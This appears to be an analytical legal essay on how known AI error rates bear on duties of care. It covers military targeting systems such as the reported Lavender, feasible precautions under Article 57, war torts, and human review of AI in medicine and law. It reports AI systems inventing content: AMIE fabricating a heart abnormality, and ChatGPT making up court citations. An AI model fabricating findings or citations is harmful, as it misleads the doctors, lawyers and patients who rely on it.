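The army also has to decide how closely a person must match the features before the system flags him. In Wolf's example, someone who matches every feature has a 99 per cent probability of being a fighter, but only half of the fighters match every feature. Requiring a complete match therefore spares almost all civilians but misses the other half of the fighters. If the army lowers the threshold to 90 per cent of the features, the system will find more fighters but also flag more civilians.

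Wolf gives no figures for the looser threshold, so suppose that it flags 800 of 1,000 fighters and that 10 per cent of the people it flags are civilians.

| | Complete match | Looser threshold | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 500 | 800 | 300 |
| Civilians flagged | 5 | 89 | 84 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 1% | 10% | 22% |

The looser threshold is wrong about more than one in five of the extra people it adds to the list, though its overall error rate appears to be one in ten. The army could keep the strict threshold for attacks and have analysts investigate the other 384 people before deciding anything about them.

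The law does not specify how certain an army must be that a person is not a civilian. Article 50 of the protocol requires an army to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain has declared that this rule applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. France makes a similar point about the safety of its troops.

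The United States has moved closer to the protocol. The earlier edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual, quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In 2023 the Department of Defense announced that its revised manual recognised a duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under the revised manual, commanders may still attack when they have some doubt. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from a law of war centre at West Point, they must decide in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

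Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for all attacks. They think it neither reflects how armies choose targets nor captures the balance the law requires. Their view makes sense when a soldier has seconds to decide whether an approaching man is armed. It is less helpful to an army that must set a numerical threshold in a program and apply it to thousands of people. Such an army could vary the threshold by situation, making it stricter when the suspect poses no immediate danger and there is time to find out more.

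### The operator and the location

Wolf describes two ways for a human operator to catch the system's mistakes. The operator can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems right, or check something the system has not considered. The embassy case shows why the second check is often better, since the reviewers there compared the target with data that contained the original error. But an extra check takes time, and the operator will sometimes reject a real fighter as a target.

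Experiments would have to establish how many errors operators catch, but an army can influence the number. Wolf mentions operators' training, their working hours, the time they have for each name, and whether they can understand how the system works. Improving any of these is a possible precaution. Giving operators more time is feasible if the benefit of sparing civilians outweighs the loss from processing fewer fighters.

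Locating a person whom an AI system has selected creates a further chance of error. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform identifies and locates him at the same moment. A system that selects people from their data gives the army a name, and the army must then find the person, perhaps by tracking a phone or matching a face. Suppose 90 per cent of the system's selections are correct, and the tracking software gives the right location 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, both will be right in only 81 per cent of cases. An army that tests each program separately could believe that it is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases when it is wrong in 19 per cent.

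### The reports about Lavender

The best-known account of such a system is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Based on anonymous intelligence sources, the article describes Lavender, software the Israeli military had reportedly used in Gaza. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone rated above a set threshold became a potential target.

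According to the article, operators usually checked only that the person was a man, because the groups had no known female fighters. A second program, Where's Daddy?, then alerted the military when he reached home, and the military would attack him there. The article's sources said the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 per cent. That is an error rate in Wolf's sense, the share of flagged people who were not militants.

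The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts examine each target independently. Wolf notes the related argument that the system is only part of a process in which the military verifies targets just as it would without AI. The facts remain in dispute, and Wolf uses the report as an illustration without assuming that it is true.

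The disagreement is mainly about what happened between the rating and the attack. If analysts investigated every name thoroughly, the 10 per cent figure applies to a list of leads, and a much smaller share of the people attacked may have been civilians. If operators checked only the person's sex, they would have caught women flagged by mistake but hardly any of the civilian men, and about one in ten of the men attacked would have been a civilian.

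On the magazine's account, the military would find it hard to show that it had done everything feasible. It knew the error rate, and it had more time to check a man returning home than a man firing a rocket. It could have raised the threshold or looked for independent evidence about each man. Israel could answer that fighters who hide among civilians are hard to find and would go on to attack its soldiers and citizens. That is a legitimate military consideration, but it does not explain why a somewhat longer check was impracticable.

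Attacking the men at home also raises the separate duty about means and methods. Wolf observes that this choice of place would appear to maximise the harm to other civilians. Even if Lavender had identified every man correctly, the military would have had to consider attacking them somewhere else.

United Nations talks have only begun to deal with systems of this kind. Dorsey points out that talks under the CCW since 2013 have focused on autonomous weapons. A draft definition of November 2024 covers systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. It would exclude Lavender as the magazine described it, because a person approved each name. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which addresses military AI more broadly but does not specify an acceptable error rate or the precautions an army must take.

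### When the error rate itself makes an attack unlawful

An army cannot defend every error rate by showing that it took every feasible precaution. The law separately forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that an army does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. Wolf argues that using a system with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the human operators do not correct the errors. An army may weigh the military drawbacks of a precaution only once its attacks meet the minimum requirements of distinction and proportionality. If attacks that rely on its best available system cannot meet those requirements, the army must not attack on the basis of that system's output.

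He does not say how high is too high, and in the Lieber Institute's commentary the real difficulty is deciding when uncertainty makes an attack indiscriminate. Some cases are clear. In the region with 20,000 fighters among 2,000,000 residents, a system is still ten times better than random selection at finding fighters if 90 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. But an army that attacked everyone on its list would attack nine civilians for every fighter, and nobody could seriously say it was aiming at fighters.

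An earlier case at the Yugoslavia tribunal treated a weapon's inaccuracy as evidence of the attacker's intent. Milan Martić was accused over the firing of Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. As the ICTY committee recounts, the judges concluded that the purpose was to terrorise civilians, because the rocket was inaccurate, there were no military objectives near where it landed, and Martić had said he meant to attack the city. An army that knew its system was nearly always wrong, and attacked on its recommendations anyway, would invite a similar inference.

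The relevant error rate is the one after human checks. Suppose a system flags 100 people, of whom 60 are civilians and 40 are fighters. If analysts correctly reject 55 of the civilians and keep all the fighters, only 5 of the 45 people left on the list are civilians, or 11 per cent. The army could lawfully use such an inaccurate system to generate leads, provided that the analysts actually catch the errors. If they approve everyone the system flags, 60 per cent of the people the army attacks will be civilians.

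## Whether "feasible" demands more than "reasonable"

An army whose target list includes 5 civilians among 45 names could check the names again. The law of armed conflict requires it to take every feasible precaution, but lawyers can read "feasible" in two ways. On the balancing reading, the army must check again only if the civilian lives saved would outweigh the military disadvantage of checking. On the stricter reading, it must check again if it practicably can, even if the disadvantage is large for the number of lives saved.

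Under the balancing reading, an army's duty resembles a hospital's under the Hand formula, but under the stricter reading, an army owes enemy civilians more care than a hospital owes its patients.

### What the drafters chose

Wolf takes the balancing view, because the usual definition of "feasible" tells armies to consider both humanitarian and military interests.

The stricter reading relies on the words "everything" and "all" in the treaty's phrases "everything feasible" and "all feasible precautions", which seem to require more than just the measures whose benefits outweigh their burdens. The French text, which has equal authority, requires everything "pratiquement possible" (practically possible).

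The drafting history also gives the stricter reading some support. Yashyna (2018), in *Precautions in Attack Under International Humanitarian Law*, recounts that the Red Cross offered governments two versions of the duty to verify targets in 1973. One required planners to "ensure" that their targets were military, and the other required them to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure it. A working group at the treaty conference later chose "feasible" over "reasonable" because many delegates found "reasonable" too subjective. Its rapporteur understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible.

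The drafters therefore considered the language of negligence and rejected it. This is good evidence that they wanted a different standard, but weaker evidence that they wanted a much stricter one, because the delegates complained that "reasonable" was subjective, not that it was lenient. They also dropped the version that would have required armies to "ensure" the result.

Article 57(4) of the treaty requires "all reasonable precautions", rather than "feasible" ones, in military operations at sea or in the air. The drafters would have had no reason to switch words if both meant the same. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also treats the two standards as different. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty describes "reasonable" as only slightly less demanding than "feasible".

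Judges have separated the two words less carefully. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that armies must take "reasonable care" to avoid injuring civilians needlessly. But it was describing an old general principle, which it said Article 57 had made more specific. The judgment therefore does not show that Article 57 requires only reasonable care.

Quéguiner's view falls between the two readings. He is wary of interpretations that put military interests first, but he explains that nobody can require an army to do the objectively impossible, and he accepts that the duty is only to take practicable measures in good faith.

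The problem with the stricter reading is that an army can always protect civilians by not attacking. If "feasible" simply meant "possible", Article 57 would forbid almost every attack that carried any risk of error. American senators faced the same problem when they wrote a law on workplace safety.

### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

In *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. A 1970 statute required the government to limit toxic materials enough to protect every worker's health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust in yarn factories to 200 micrograms per cubic metre. The manufacturers argued that OSHA first had to show that the health benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the cost.

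They had proposed a limit of 500, at which a quarter of the workers would have developed at least the mildest grade of the disease. At 200, about 13 per cent still would. A trade union wanted a limit of 100, which OSHA rejected because the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

The Court upheld the limit of 200 for yarn factories. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable. The Court observed that when Congress wants an agency to weigh costs against benefits, it says so in the law. For example, a 1978 law on offshore drilling excuses companies from using safety technology if the extra benefits clearly do not justify the extra costs.

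The Court also explained why an agency could not apply both tests. If balancing supported a dust limit of 1,000 and feasibility supported a limit of 500, an agency that had to satisfy both would always set the limit at 1,000, and the word "feasible" would have no effect.

During the debates on the statute, Senator Peter Dominick warned that the surest way to remove a danger might be to ban the occupation. Congress kept the word "feasible" partly to rule out such bans. A supporter of the stricter reading of Article 57 could similarly argue that an army must take every precaution that still allows it to carry out a lawful attack.

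Even the American test does not require a precaution that achieves nothing. The Court suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might not be able to insist on five. Cost matters too, but only when it is very high. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, lower courts accept a limit as economically feasible if it does not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some marginal firms fail. OSHA presumes that a limit is economically feasible if it costs an industry less than 1 per cent of its revenue and less than 10 per cent of its profits.

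*Donovan* shows that a court can give "feasible" a strict meaning, but not that the word has this meaning in Article 57. The American statute did not require OSHA to consider business interests alongside workers' health. The usual definition of "feasible" in the law of armed conflict mentions military considerations, and a court would have to give those words some effect.

### The English test in between

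English workplace safety law often requires what is "reasonably practicable". Solicitors Journal's *Reasonable practicability* quotes the Court of Appeal, which explained that the term is narrower than "physically possible". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith allowed a mine owner to omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Asquith did not give a ratio, but guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive mentions figures suggested at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These were a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, and a factor of 10 for high risks to the public.

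### Rereading every scan

The hospital group has already reread the 10,000 scans on which its AI was least confident. Rereading the other 90,000 would cost 1,800,000 and prevent harm worth 600,000.

| Test | When the group may leave the 90,000 scans unread | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The cost exceeds the benefit | Excused |
| Gross disproportion | The cost greatly exceeds the benefit | Arguable at three to one |
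| Practicability | Nobody could do it, or the cost would be ruinous | Not excused |

Under the practicability test, the group would have to reread everything if it could find enough radiologists. If it had revenue of 300,000,000 and profits of 25,000,000, the cost would be 0.6 per cent of revenue and 7.2 per cent of profits. A typical hospital group with those accounts would pass OSHA's affordability test. But if there were no more radiologists to hire, rereading everything would not be feasible at any price.

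The Sizewell figures don't settle the middle result. A patient could argue that a factor of three is too low when the danger is an undiagnosed cancer. The group could reply that rereading any one of these scans has only a 1 in 6,000 chance of catching a miss, and that not every miss is fatal.

A judge might also divide the scans into batches. If the next 10,000 contain six misses that a radiologist would catch, even the balancing test requires the group to reread them. Rereading the remaining 80,000 would then cost 1,600,000 and catch nine such misses, worth 360,000, a ratio of more than four to one. If the judge treated any ratio above three to one as gross disproportion, the group would have to continue as long as each batch of 10,000 contained at least two such misses.

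The practicability test has no similar stopping point. After radiologists have reread all 100,000 scans, 15 misses remain, and they might find a few of those on a third reading. The group would have to keep paying for new readings until radiologists found no more misses or the group ran short of money or staff. Each new reading also takes time radiologists could spend treating other patients, and a court applying the test strictly would have trouble taking that into account.

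An army would have the same problem with a target list. If each further check found one more civilian but allowed 20 fighters to escape, the stricter reading would require the check as long as the attack could still go ahead. The balancing reading might allow the army to skip a check that would save one civilian for every fighter who escaped. A gross disproportion test avoids both results and gives some force to the words "everything" and "all", but no state has adopted it in a declaration, so it is a possible reading of Article 57, not an established one.

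### The standards side by side

| | Negligence | "Reasonably practicable" in England | "Feasible" in US workplaces | "Feasible" in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | Everyone's | The employer's money, time and trouble | Costs that threaten the industry | Military costs, including danger to troops |
| Effect of common practice | Evidence of care; often decisive for professionals | Relevant but not decisive | No limit in law, but often one in practice | No excuse, but it can shape customary law |
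| Who must prove the point | The victim | The employer | OSHA when it sets a limit; later the employer | No general rule |
| What victims obtain | Damages | Damages in *Edwards*; now usually only for negligence | Workers' compensation, regardless of fault | Usually nothing, or a voluntary payment |

The best moral argument for demanding more than balancing in war is that the attacker benefits from a risk that civilians bear. A hospital's patients bear the risk of an AI error in exchange for a better chance of diagnosis, and mill workers at least receive wages, but a civilian whom an enemy's software mistakes for a fighter gets nothing in return. The attacker's savings are therefore a weaker justification for the risk, especially if they are only financial. Yashyna nevertheless reports that a study group of the International Law Association treated financial cost as relevant to feasibility.

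Common practice can weaken even a strict standard. In principle, OSHA can set a limit that no firm yet meets, if somebody has at least conceived of the necessary technology and industry could develop it in time. But OSHA must support its limits with substantial evidence, which it gets mostly from site visits, industry surveys and experts familiar with existing practice. The *Harvard Law Review* note concludes that OSHA therefore struggles to require more than common industry practice can achieve.

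The note gives the example of hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer. OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre but settled on 5. It estimated that 10 to 45 of every 1,000 workers exposed at that level over a working life would still die of lung cancer as a result. Respirators could have reduced exposure further, but OSHA did not count them when it worked out the lowest feasible limit.

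The same could happen in war if armies judge what is feasible by what other armies do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may gradually weaken as states accept less human judgement. This danger is greater in war than in a factory because state practice helps create customary law.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the numbers are uncertain. Suppose a judge cannot tell from the evidence whether rereading a batch of scans would have saved more than it cost. The patient loses in negligence because she has to prove the breach, whereas under *Edwards* the group loses because it has to prove its excuse. The burden shifts in American workplaces, where OSHA must show that its limit is feasible for the industry, but a cotton mill that later wanted an exemption from installing ventilation had to show that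 installing it was infeasible.

Article 57 does not say who must prove that a precaution was feasible. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of proof, but other courts may assign it differently. The relevant facts usually include military secrets, as Yashyna notes, so if families had to show that another check was practicable, an army could often win by disclosing nothing. An army that had to prove the check impracticable would lose if it stayed silent, just as the Coal Board lost because its evidence was poor.

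### Time pressure that an army creates for itself

Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping another check if its own choice of an AI-enabled method caused the shortage. It cites Project ASGARD, a targeting system that the British Army tested in Estonia in 2025. The system's supporters say it can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes.

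The briefing repeats press reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced. At that speed, ten officers could get through 14,400 names in an eight-hour day, compared with 240 if they spent 20 minutes on each. If the reports are accurate, the officers were short of time largely because of how many names they tried to process, rather than because of anything the men on the list were doing.

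Negligence law already has a similar principle. Courts judge a driver leniently if she has to react to a sudden emergency, but not if she caused it by speeding. Likewise, a hospital that gives each radiologist twice as many scans as she can read properly would have a poor defence if she rushed and missed a tumour.

Human Rights Watch's principle is persuasive, but its limits are unclear. Speed can be a real military advantage. If a rocket crew will move within five minutes, for example, an army has to act quickly to hit it, whether or not it owns fast software. An army may also choose to attack many targets at once because a slower campaign would give the enemy time to hide. On the balancing reading, losing those targets would still count as a military disadvantage.

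A fair test is to ask what would have happened if the army had waited. If a suspected fighter sleeps at home every night, the army can usually check his name again tomorrow. AI should make this easier, since software that finds a suspect in an hour instead of two days leaves almost two days for checking him. An army that uses all the saved time to attack more people should have to justify that choice.

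### What victims can obtain

Most civilians whom an army injures by mistake have no legal right to compensation. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates the treaty to pay compensation "if the case demands", but governments normally make such claims against each other. China obtained millions of dollars for the bombing of its Belgrade embassy, but a family in a poor or defeated country has no government with similar influence.

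Suing in the attacker's own courts is difficult. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat. In Britain, the doctrine of combat immunity protects the armed forces from negligence claims about active operations. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court interpreted the doctrine narrowly and allowed soldiers' families to pursue claims about equipment and training. A lawyer could use the same reasoning to challenge a choice of AI system made months before a battle. But the Crown act of state doctrine can still bar foreign civilians' claims over military operations that the government authorised abroad.

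A German case shows how these obstacles can combine. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016. It held that the German law on compensation for official wrongdoing does not cover military operations abroad, and that the colonel had not breached his duty anyway. The German government had already voluntarily paid about $5,000 per family.

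Victims usually cannot get a remedy from their own courts either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing Italian courts to hear claims over Nazi war crimes. If immunity covers deliberate massacres, it will almost certainly cover harm caused by a software error.

A few claims do succeed. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for its 2007 bombing of a walled compound in Afghanistan, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. If other courts took the same approach, armies would have a reason to keep records of what their AI systems recommended and how analysts checked it.

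Better access to courts would still not help everyone. If an army takes every feasible precaution and its attack is otherwise lawful, it owes nothing to the civilians it kills by mistake. They are in the same position as the 30 patients whose tumours the hospital group misses despite taking reasonable care.

In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should pay for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons, since there may be no individual who intended the harm. She called these violations "war torts". In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. Prosecutors could still bring war crimes charges against individuals, just as a driver can face both a criminal trial and a lawsuit.

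War torts would give armies a financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose a state had to pay 400,000 for each civilian it killed, and another check of the 45 names would cost 500,000 and spare two of the five civilians. The check would save the state 800,000 in compensation, which is more than it would cost. The payments would also reach families who could never prove what precautions the army had omitted.

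A rich state might pay and continue as before, especially if it set the payments as low as those at Kunduz. An attacker might also object to paying the full amount when its enemy had hidden fighters among civilians, though a tribunal could divide the cost between the two sides. The greatest obstacle is that states would have to agree to the scheme, and those that bomb most often would expect to pay the most.

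## Whether human checking makes a known error rate acceptable

When an AI system is known to make errors, deployers often have a person check its work. A radiologist signs the report, a lawyer signs the brief, and an officer approves each name on a target list. The benefit depends mainly on how many of the system's errors the reviewer catches.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 cases and is wrong about 100 of them. If reviewers reject half of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones, they accept 950 flags, of which 50 are wrong. One accepted flag in 19 is then still wrong, compared with one in ten before the review. More generally, if a share *e* of the flags is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of accepted flags that are wrong is:

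e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

To cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, reviewers would have to catch 91 of the 100 wrong flags in a batch of 1,000. They may also reject some correct flags. If they catch half of the wrong flags but reject a tenth of the correct ones, they lose 90 correct flags, and 50 of the 860 they accept are still wrong (5.8 per cent).

Reviewers who look only at flagged cases cannot find false negatives. For example, if a hospital's doctors review a scan only when the AI reports a tumour, they will not find the tumours in scans that the AI wrongly marks as clear.

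### How many errors reviewers catch

People tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from mid-2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers offered half of the doctors recommendations without errors, and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three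 of the six cases.

The doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with flawed advice, a gap of 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62 per cent right on the other three. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

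A larger trial used mistakes that a real program had made. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with the program PulmoFoundation and once without it, four weeks apart. They were right 83.2 per cent of the time alone and 91.7 per cent with the program. But when the program was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of 120 readings. If reviewers of the 1,000 flags caught errors at that rate, about 8 per cent of the flags they accepted would be wrong.

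Most of those uncaught errors were not due to automation bias. The cases the program got wrong were mostly hard for people too. The pathologists gave the program's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the program. They abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 12.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a similar pattern among 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 simulated consultations. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3 per cent without one. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. That difference could be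 due to chance.

A deployer therefore cannot estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the AI's error rate by the human checker's. If an AI misses 5 per cent of tumours and radiologists miss 10 per cent, the two together would miss 0.5 per cent only if their errors were unrelated. In the hospital group's more realistic figures, radiologists find 90 per cent of tumours when they work alone, but would find only 70 per cent of those the AI misses (35 of 50).

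Some experiments have found much stronger automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Because so many of the suggestions were wrong, a hospital should not expect the same figures from a program that rarely errs. Its radiologists might catch even fewer of the program's errors, because people watch a reliable machine less closely.

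A doctor can read an image correctly and still choose the wrong treatment plan. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside misleading AI estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they chose the treatment plan that matched the AI's mistake. A hospital that audits only its doctors' readings would miss these errors.

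Time pressure may make human checking less reliable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did move participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones.

In the pathology trial, the pathologists who reviewed PulmoFoundation's answers were right in 91.7 per cent of readings, whereas a hospital that accepted every answer would have been right in 97.7 per cent. The pathologists corrected 26 of the program's errors, but they gave a wrong diagnosis in more than 300 readings where the program was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using chatbots, and the doctors did not clearly do better than the AI alone in any of them.

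That is not a reason to dismiss the pathologists, because the same program did far worse at predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose lymph nodes were cancer-free. But a deployer that relies on human review to make a known error rate acceptable needs to have measured the errors with and without the review.

### Checks that worked

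In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in which doctors made fewer errors with AI help. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients who might have an inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist used AMIE, a Google AI system, and another worked without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of those made with AMIE and 24.3 per cent of those made without it. The assisted assessments also left out important content half as often.

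AMIE sometimes invented findings. In one case it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The cardiologists reported a probable and clinically significant invention in 6.5 per cent of cases, a figure that excludes any inventions they failed to notice. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so its results cannot separate the value of the AI's advice from the value of checking it.

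The checks may have worked partly because the cardiologists had information AMIE lacked. AMIE read only written test reports, while the cardiologists could also look at the scans and heart traces. Those who reviewed the target before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had no such independent information.

Concentrating a check where errors are likely can also improve it. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, software sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44 per cent less reading work. False positives did not rise significantly. Cancers that appeared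 between screenings, which include those the readers missed, were 12 per cent less common, though that difference could be due to chance. The hospital group's targeted rereading follows the same principle, and MASAI is good evidence that it can work with real patients.

A program can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low, so that the doctor decides without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found in a randomised experiment that this reduced the harm from wrong answers but increased false negatives. False negatives are the more harmful mistake for a hospital looking for tumours, so hiding the AI's answer on the hospital group's 10,000 lowest-confidence scans might not help. The group could try both methods on old scans whose results it already knows.

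### Errors the user cannot see

Selbst argues that users are no longer at fault when no amount of care would have revealed an error to them, and that errors then become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". Negligence law has usually adapted to new machines as people learned what counts as careful use. He doubts that this will happen with AI, because companies keep their systems secret and change them quickly, and a system that works well in one place may fail in another.

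He also rejects relying on product liability alone, because a doctor could then escape her duty of care by "buying a fancier computer" and sending her patients to sue its manufacturer. He would prefer legislation that requires developers to make AI interpretable and transparent, so that users can exercise care again.

The pathology trial supports his argument for the 81 readings in which the pathologists would have been wrong anyway, but not for the 12 in which they gave up a correct diagnosis, or for the invented heart abnormality, which a cardiologist exposed with one question. Whether an error is foreseeable to the user depends on what she could have checked, which differs between errors made by the same system.

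Selbst treats the limits of human attention as a separate difficulty. A court will find it hard to call a doctor careless for following a wrong suggestion that most trained doctors would have followed. But the experiments are public, so the hospital's managers can foresee that tired staff will approve some wrong answers. The patient therefore has a better claim against the hospital for how it organised the checking than against the doctor who did it.

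### Invented citations and inattentive drivers

Courts have had no such difficulty with lawyers who file invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers opposing a motion to dismiss cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts that the judge found the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers and kept defending the opinions after others questioned whether they existed.

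The English High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). A barrister had relied on five non-existent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI to write the document, and the court referred her to her regulator. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources.

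These were disciplinary decisions rather than negligence claims, but a client who lost money because of an invented case would have a strong claim under any of the standards of care. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists by looking up the citation, which takes a minute or two and requires no understanding of how the chatbot works. Because the check is so quick and reliable, skipping it is harder to excuse when the lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases.

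Drivers, by contrast, have to watch the machine continuously. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in which the driver had looked away, Tesla relied on an industry standard requiring drivers to supervise. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to find a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

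The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and punitive damages made up most of the total award. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and wrote that the evidence had "more than supported" it.

Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) announced a brief from business groups asking the court to set the verdict aside. They argue from custom, saying the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

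If the verdict survives, it will be a useful precedent for people injured when a human check fails. The jury blamed the driver most, but held Tesla partly responsible even though he had a duty to watch the road. The case concerned a manufacturer's product, so it does not settle what a hospital owes when its radiologist stops paying attention. The reasoning is similar, though, because the manufacturer and the hospital both chose to rely on a person whose attention they could expect to lapse.

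In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been streaming a television show. Htin points out that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system.

### Proposals for better checks

In a 2026 digest published by Harvard's law and technology journal, Htin proposed applying the Hand formula to the human oversight itself. A deployer would be negligent if it relied on a person to check the AI without designing the work around what people can do. For example, it could require judges to enter their own reasoning before they see a risk score, or have doctors practise on cases in which the AI is wrong. Htin thinks that if a deployer saved money by skipping such steps and serious harm followed,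 its breach would be "mathematically evident".

A court could do the calculation with the hospital group's figures. The group expects its targeted rereading to catch 20 misses. Suppose radiologists catch that many only if they reread a scan before seeing the AI's answer, and catch just 12 if they see the answer first. Rereading without the answer takes longer and costs an extra 5 per scan, or 50,000 for the 10,000 scans. It catches eight more misses, which prevents harm worth 320,000, so the group would be negligent to let its radiologists see the answer first.

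If reading without seeing the system's answer caught only one more miss, it would cost more than it saved, and the group could leave it out. So nobody can tell whether leaving it out is a breach until someone has measured how many more misses it catches. A hospital can do this by slipping old scans with known tumours into its radiologists' work and counting how many they find.

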